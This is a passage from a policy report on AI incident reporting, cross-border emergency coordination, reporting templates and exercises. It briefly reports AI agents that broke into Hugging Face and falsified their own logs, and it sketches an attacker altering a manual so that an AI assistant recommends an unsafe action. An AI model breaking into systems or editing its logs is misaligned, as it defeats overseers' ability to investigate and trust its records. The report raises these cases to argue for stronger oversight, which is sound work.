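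Similar ideas exist in China. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) write that Chinese authorities now treat AI incidents as a possible source of catastrophe, comparable to epidemics and natural disasters. The paper proposes that developers commit to safety measures in advance. If companies in both countries filed such plans, officials would at least have something specific to discuss over the new channel.

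The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, focuses on what governments do after they receive a report. Its *AI security policy* argues that "reporting is not response" and that the United States has no federal plan for an AI system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. The organisation works with American and European officials to test how existing AI laws would cope with a national security crisis. The delayed response to Ebola in 2014 supports its argument, since the WHO lost months despite having the report.

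The most ambitious plan comes from Truby's *TIME* essay *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, which calls for governments to agree on a definition of an AI emergency, a severity scale, triggers and a global coordinator within the United Nations. An AI emergency would be an extraordinary event that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds any one country's ability to cope. Suspected AI involvement would be enough, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage.

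Under this plan, every country would have a contact point reachable day and night. Governments would exchange essential information within minutes and keep authenticated radio links in case digital networks fail. They would also list containment measures in advance, such as slowing risky AI services or switching infrastructure to manual control. Truby chose the UN because it includes countries without advanced AI and would reduce duplication between rival alliances.

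The 30-hour outage would fall well below the definition's high threshold. Officials would still need a lower alert level at which to compare reports, or they might not recognise an emergency until it was too large for them to handle.

The UN is far from filling this coordinating role. Its AI panel of 40 experts, which the General Assembly established in 2025, is scientific and has no regulatory powers (UN News, 2026). *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, a July 2026 opinion article from the National University of Singapore, calls for a new international AI agency. Truby thinks governments can connect existing institutions, which would be quicker but would leave the coordinator dependent on bodies with their own priorities.

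### Sovereignty, misuse and delay

Governments may not want an outside body to decide when an event on their territory is an international emergency, especially if it involves computers that their armed forces also use. The nuclear convention avoids much of this problem by leaving out weapons and asking for information without a right of inspection. An AI agreement could do the same. Truby's containment measures are harder to defend against this objection because a request to slow down an AI service would affect a country's economy. Truby answers that emergency powers must be lawful, proportionate and open to review. Governments could also accept the duty to notify first and argue about containment later.

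The fear that rivals will misuse shared information is well founded. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials recommended talks with China partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read that too, which gives them a reason to share as little as possible. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. A first notice could contain only the time, the affected service and whether the sender believes it was an attack. This would protect technical secrets, but it would not prevent commercial punishment of the kind South Africa suffered.

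Slow negotiation is the easiest of these problems to exaggerate. Disasters made both the nuclear convention and the revision of the health regulations urgent. Countries adopted the convention five months after Chernobyl, and it took effect a month later. WHO members called for revised health regulations in 1995 and finished them ten years later, after SARS had shown how much they needed them.

Chatham House wants governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now, so that they only have to sign them in a crisis. It also suggests protocols that international organisations could use without waiting for states to agree. The Financial Stability Board, for example, could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI. This may be the quickest option, since the authorities already know each other and share a reporting format, FIRE. In the 30-hour outage, these arrangements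 could put the German and French supervisors in touch with their American counterparts on Tuesday evening, but someone would still have to alert the hospital separately.

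## How reports and exercises lead to fixes

A report can sit unread while the failure it describes is still spreading. Suppose that in the 30-hour outage the hospital sends its early warning on Tuesday afternoon, and an officer on the French cyber response team opens it. The officer first has to triage the report, or decide how urgent it is. The hospital is coping with paper records, so the report could reasonably wait until morning. But if the officer can see that a payment firm named the same AI model in a report a few hours earlier, both reports become urgent. Triage therefore has to include comparing reports, because a search on Friday would find the match too late. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no standard method for triaging AI incidents, so German and French officials could rank the same outage differently.

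Officials can warn the model's other users before anyone knows the cause. They need only report that two organisations have lost the service and advise others to check their backups. Meanwhile, the provider looks for the cause and repairs it, and someone should later confirm that the repair worked. Organisers can then base an exercise on the event to test whether the same people would spot a similar failure sooner.

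The early steps are hard even inside one company. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024 with those in its other cloud services. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents (the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite) and 13.7% of the others. These people included Microsoft engineers as well as customers, so the figure doesn't show how many failures outsiders found first. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft may have improved its monitors since.

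The false alarm rate was 11.0% for the AI services and 3.8% for the others. Engineers often had to pass AI incidents from team to team, and took about 70% longer on average to bring them under control. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious AI incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes were code changes, because engineers under time pressure preferred quicker remedies such as going back to an earlier version. This is sensible during an outage but may leave the bug in place, and an authority that closes its file when service returns would not learn whether the bug was fixed.

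### What investigators need and what reports contain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) looks for causes in three places: how developers built and trained the agent, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it handled the task, such as misreading a request. To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and details of the tools it could use. In the grid operator's case, an AI assistant recommends an unsafe switching action because an attacker has altered a manual. A log of the documents the assistant retrieved would lead an investigator to the manual, but a copy of its final answer would not. The agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified parts of their own logs, so companies also need to keep logs where an agent cannot edit them.

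Incident reports contain much less. Sidhu and colleagues compared the European Commission's templates with the OECD's format and a proposal from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The Commission asks when an incident started, ended and was detected, but does not define these dates. In the 30-hour outage, one company might give the end date as Wednesday, when service returned, and another might give the day, weeks later, when the hospital cleared its backlog of referrals.

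The Commission also asks for the software version, which could help officials find other customers with the same defect. CSET wants fuller technical documentation. The Commission relies on open questions about causes, while the OECD offers categories such as human error, misuse and overreliance, and asks whether the AI system was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Officials can count categories easily, but free text lets people report a cause that nobody anticipated.

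Interacting systems are harder to record. The OECD's format has a field for them, but Sidhu and colleagues say how a report should capture each system's contribution is still an open question. The Commission's questions about impact focus on users, so a report could count the hospital's clerks but not the patients whose referrals were late. Sidhu and colleagues propose their own reporting template to fill some of these gaps.

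### How nine other industries handle reports

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim studied nine safety-critical US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe a reporting system's design along seven dimensions. The table applies these dimensions to American aviation's best-known voluntary system and to the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk AI.

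| Dimension | Options | Aviation Safety Reporting System | AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Some of both |
| Who reports to whom | Companies, employees, users, the public, other outsiders or governments | Aviation workers report to NASA | Mostly providers to national authorities |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Safety and rights |
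| Closeness to harm | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss or actual harm | Unsafe events and hazardous situations | Actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | NASA removes identifying details | The authority knows who reported |
| What happens next | Sharing, publication, investigation or regulatory action | Alerts, newsletters and a public database | The authority must act within seven days |

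Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals call for opposite designs. A pilot who expects a fine for admitting a mistake will probably keep quiet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, therefore had NASA, which has no power over airlines, run its voluntary reporting system. With certain exceptions, the FAA can't use the reports to punish anyone.

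The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's safety newsletter, *CALLBACK*. An analyst reads each one and removes anything that could identify the sender, but keeps the details that matter for safety. If the report suggests a wider hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can act on it. NASA describes one case in which a pilot warned that a concrete area beside a runway at Los Angeles airport looked like a taxiway but led nowhere, so an aircraft could run off the paved surface. NASA sent a notice, and the recipient reviewed the problem and took corrective action.

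NASA has issued about 8,150 alerts from 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. The other reports are still useful, because researchers, regulators and accident investigators can search the database for patterns. But NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. In each year from 1999 to 2006, only 24% to 36% of its alerts and notices received a response, according to archived ASRS figures. Some recipients may have fixed the problem without replying, but NASA could not be sure. Pilots came to trust NASA partly because it lacked the powers it would have needed to demand an answer.

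The rail industry copied the design with much less success. Railroad workers can report close calls to NASA and are then protected from discipline by their employer and enforcement by the regulator. Each railroad has to agree on the terms with the regulator and its unions. By August 2022, only 23 of nearly 800 American railroads had joined, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022). Participants told GAO that they had gained safety information and a better safety culture, but Wei and Heim report that some railroads left because they thought the system was ineffective. GAO recommended sharing the findings with the whole industry, which would at least show other railroads what they could gain by joining.

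AI looks more like rail than aviation here. Developers compete fiercely and are reluctant to disclose how their models work, and their staff have almost no unions to negotiate protection for them.

Pesticide reporting is a better model for harm that appears far from the manufacturer. A farm worker who falls ill sees a doctor, not the chemical company. Doctors, poison control centres, laboratories and state agencies all report into a chain of local, state and national systems, and each level passes on information that matters beyond its own area. AI users may behave the same way. In a European poll about faulty consumer products, 81% of people who had a problem told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. The French hospital would probably call its software supplier first, so an effective reporting chain has to include that supplier.

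### Evidence that reporting improves safety

The best measured results come from data breach reporting. Wei and Heim cite Kesari, who found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. Some states had exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

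These results are encouraging, but complaints are an imperfect measure of harm. Companies probably became more careful because they feared exposure, so the results provide evidence for accountability but little evidence about whether officials learned anything from the reports.

Most of the evidence that reporting leads to learning is indirect. Aviation's system has revealed hazards that no other source had recorded, but Wei and Heim don't estimate how many accidents it prevented. Such an estimate is difficult because flying has become safer for many reasons. The rail regulator tracks corrective actions to measure the effect of its close-call system. However, the Federal Railroad Administration (2026) sponsored an evaluation at one of the largest railroads that examined how the railroad was running its pilot scheme, not whether it had fewer accidents.

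Wei and Heim left out systems designed mainly for emergency response, so their cases are a better guide to preventing the next failure than to catching one that is still spreading. They also did not weigh the costs of reporting against the benefits, and nobody appears to have measured whether reporting AI incidents reduces harm.

### Duties, secrecy and penalties

The case for compulsory reporting is strongest for serious harm. By one estimate, 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's main database come from device manufacturers that are legally required to report.

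A duty works badly if companies can argue about what it covers. When American car safety officials made vague requests for documents about defects, manufacturers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same defect.

Voluntary reporting is better suited to near misses and to problems that only an employee or customer has noticed. In one hospital study, 82% of safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, so a system that covered only major harm would have missed more than 99% of incidents. Governments can combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, for example by requiring developers to report outages and unauthorised access and letting hospitals and engineers report anything else.

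Confidentiality makes people more willing to report. In a survey of health care providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if courts could not obtain them. Companies also have good reason to hide unrepaired security flaws. But *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that if developers keep reports to themselves, nobody outside can analyse the causes or hold the developers to account. Official secrecy can have a similar effect. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) notes that reports under the EU AI Act go to different authorities with no mandate to combine or publish them, and that California exempts its reports from public records law.

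Aviation's compromise of publishing the hazard and concealing the reporter needs adjusting for a shared AI model. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but a warning about a failed model is of little use unless it names the model. An authority could name the model and the fault without revealing which hospital reported it. The developer would lose some privacy, but a service with thousands of business customers can hardly keep an outage secret.

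People also disagree about who should investigate. Regulators can force a company to act, but they may avoid looking for incidents that would expose their own failures. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but does not regulate. Outside experts and the companies involved can take part in its investigations, and companies have an incentive to cooperate because they get access to the findings. A similar board for AI would need a legal right of access to logs and staff. Otherwise, it would have to accept whatever conditions the developer set, as the investigators of the Hugging Face breach did. It would also need a regulator to turn its recommendations into orders.

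People who favor penalties and people who favor protection often have different acts in mind. A government can fine a company for concealing an incident and still promise not to punish it for honestly reporting a near miss. Wei and Heim found wide agreement that nobody should be punished for reporting their own near miss, and India plans to attach no penalties to reports in its AI incident database. Protection is harder to justify after serious harm, because victims may need the report as evidence. But companies may write fewer documents if they expect all of them to appear in court, which would leave investigators with less information. A government could avoid most of this problem by protecting the report while letting courts obtain the underlying logs.

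### What databases built from news can show

Because so few official reports are public, researchers rely on databases of news stories about AI failures. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the count in these databases can rise because journalists are reporting more, people are using AI more, or each use has become more harmful. If incidents double while use triples, the rate of harm per use has fallen by a third.

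Entries also differ greatly in how many cases of harm they cover. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, and found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries each recorded one death, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm, because a few of them summarised the experiences of many users. The sixfold rise in entries is therefore a poor measure of how much the harm changed.

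Databases can establish the minimum harm that has occurred and provide leads, such as several stories about the same product in one week. But related events may appear as separate entries, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children. A researcher could therefore overlook a real cluster because each story named a different company. One incident may also appear in several databases, so a researcher could mistake one widely reported failure for a cluster. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) drew on 9,705 news articles from three collections without first removing such duplicates.

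Incident records usually don't show how a failure passed from one company to the next. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* records only the failure closest to the harm. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links each incident to the company that provided or used the AI system, but its main analysis leaves out suppliers of components such as a general-purpose model. In the 30-hour outage, those methods could link the hospital's trouble to the French software firm but miss the California company.

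News coverage also favours sudden events and large companies in English-speaking countries. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), which looks at India, adds that general-purpose databases with voluntary reporting miss incidents in critical infrastructure. News coverage is most useful when the supplier discloses the failure. Reporters connected Google's London failure with Revolut's on the same day, but a less visible problem, such as a decline in the quality of a model's answers, might never make the news.

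### Which countries cover near misses

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed public evidence on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. About six of them had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. To qualify, a country needed an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report AI incidents and published records of dealing with specific incidents since 2024.

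The assessment checked separately whether each country's rules covered near misses, but it published results only for whole groups of questions. Readers therefore can't tell which countries passed that check, and a country could get the top grade without covering near misses. The report also doesn't identify the countries with published records of handling incidents. Rules that cover near misses include Korea's guidelines for financial firms and the EU's NIS2, both on a voluntary basis. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI.

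About 40% of the countries assessed had stable arrangements for responding to incidents and reviewing them afterwards. Fewer than 30% had them for sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises. The assessment relied on public documents, so some countries may have unpublished arrangements.

### From reports to exercises and back

Exercise organisers can learn from reports on real incidents about dependencies they would not have thought of. After Google's report on the London failure, any organiser could write a scenario in which a service keeps two of its three copies in one place. Players would start with only the alarms that customers saw, and would have to ask where the copies were. To avoid preparing players only for an exact repeat, the organiser could move the weakness to another service, such as the system that checks an AI model's answers for harmful content.

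An authority with confidential reports could do this without exposing anyone. It could combine several similar incidents and change the names, but keep the order in which each organisation learned each fact, because the timing shows where people lost hours.

Exercises can also test the reporting lines. Players could fill in the real forms, clearly marked as a drill, and send them to the offices that would receive them in a real incident, instead of just saying that they would notify the authorities. For the 30-hour outage, organisers could mix the hospital's and payment firms' reports with 40 unrelated ones. They would then time how long officials took to connect the right reports and warn other users, and count any false connections. If nobody found the link because the forms had no space for the supplier's name, the authorities could add one and run the drill again with a different supplier.

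The World Internet Conference report recommends steps in this direction, including joint exercises and pilot schemes to test reporting procedures. But its assessment of the 24 countries includes no question on whether real incidents shape exercises or whether exercises change reporting rules.

CISA, the European Central Bank and ENISA all run exercises or tests and receive incident reports, but they do the two separately. CISA's AI exercises led to its playbook. None of the three appears to have published a case in which an AI incident report became an exercise, the exercise led to a change, and a later test showed that the change worked.

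ENISA may be best placed to turn incident reports into exercises, because the summaries of NIS2 reports it receives cover many sectors and countries. The summaries are anonymous and arrive after a delay, but that matters little for writing a scenario. ENISA could pick a type of failure that several countries have reported, rewrite it as separate local reports, and test whether those countries' response teams can find the common cause.
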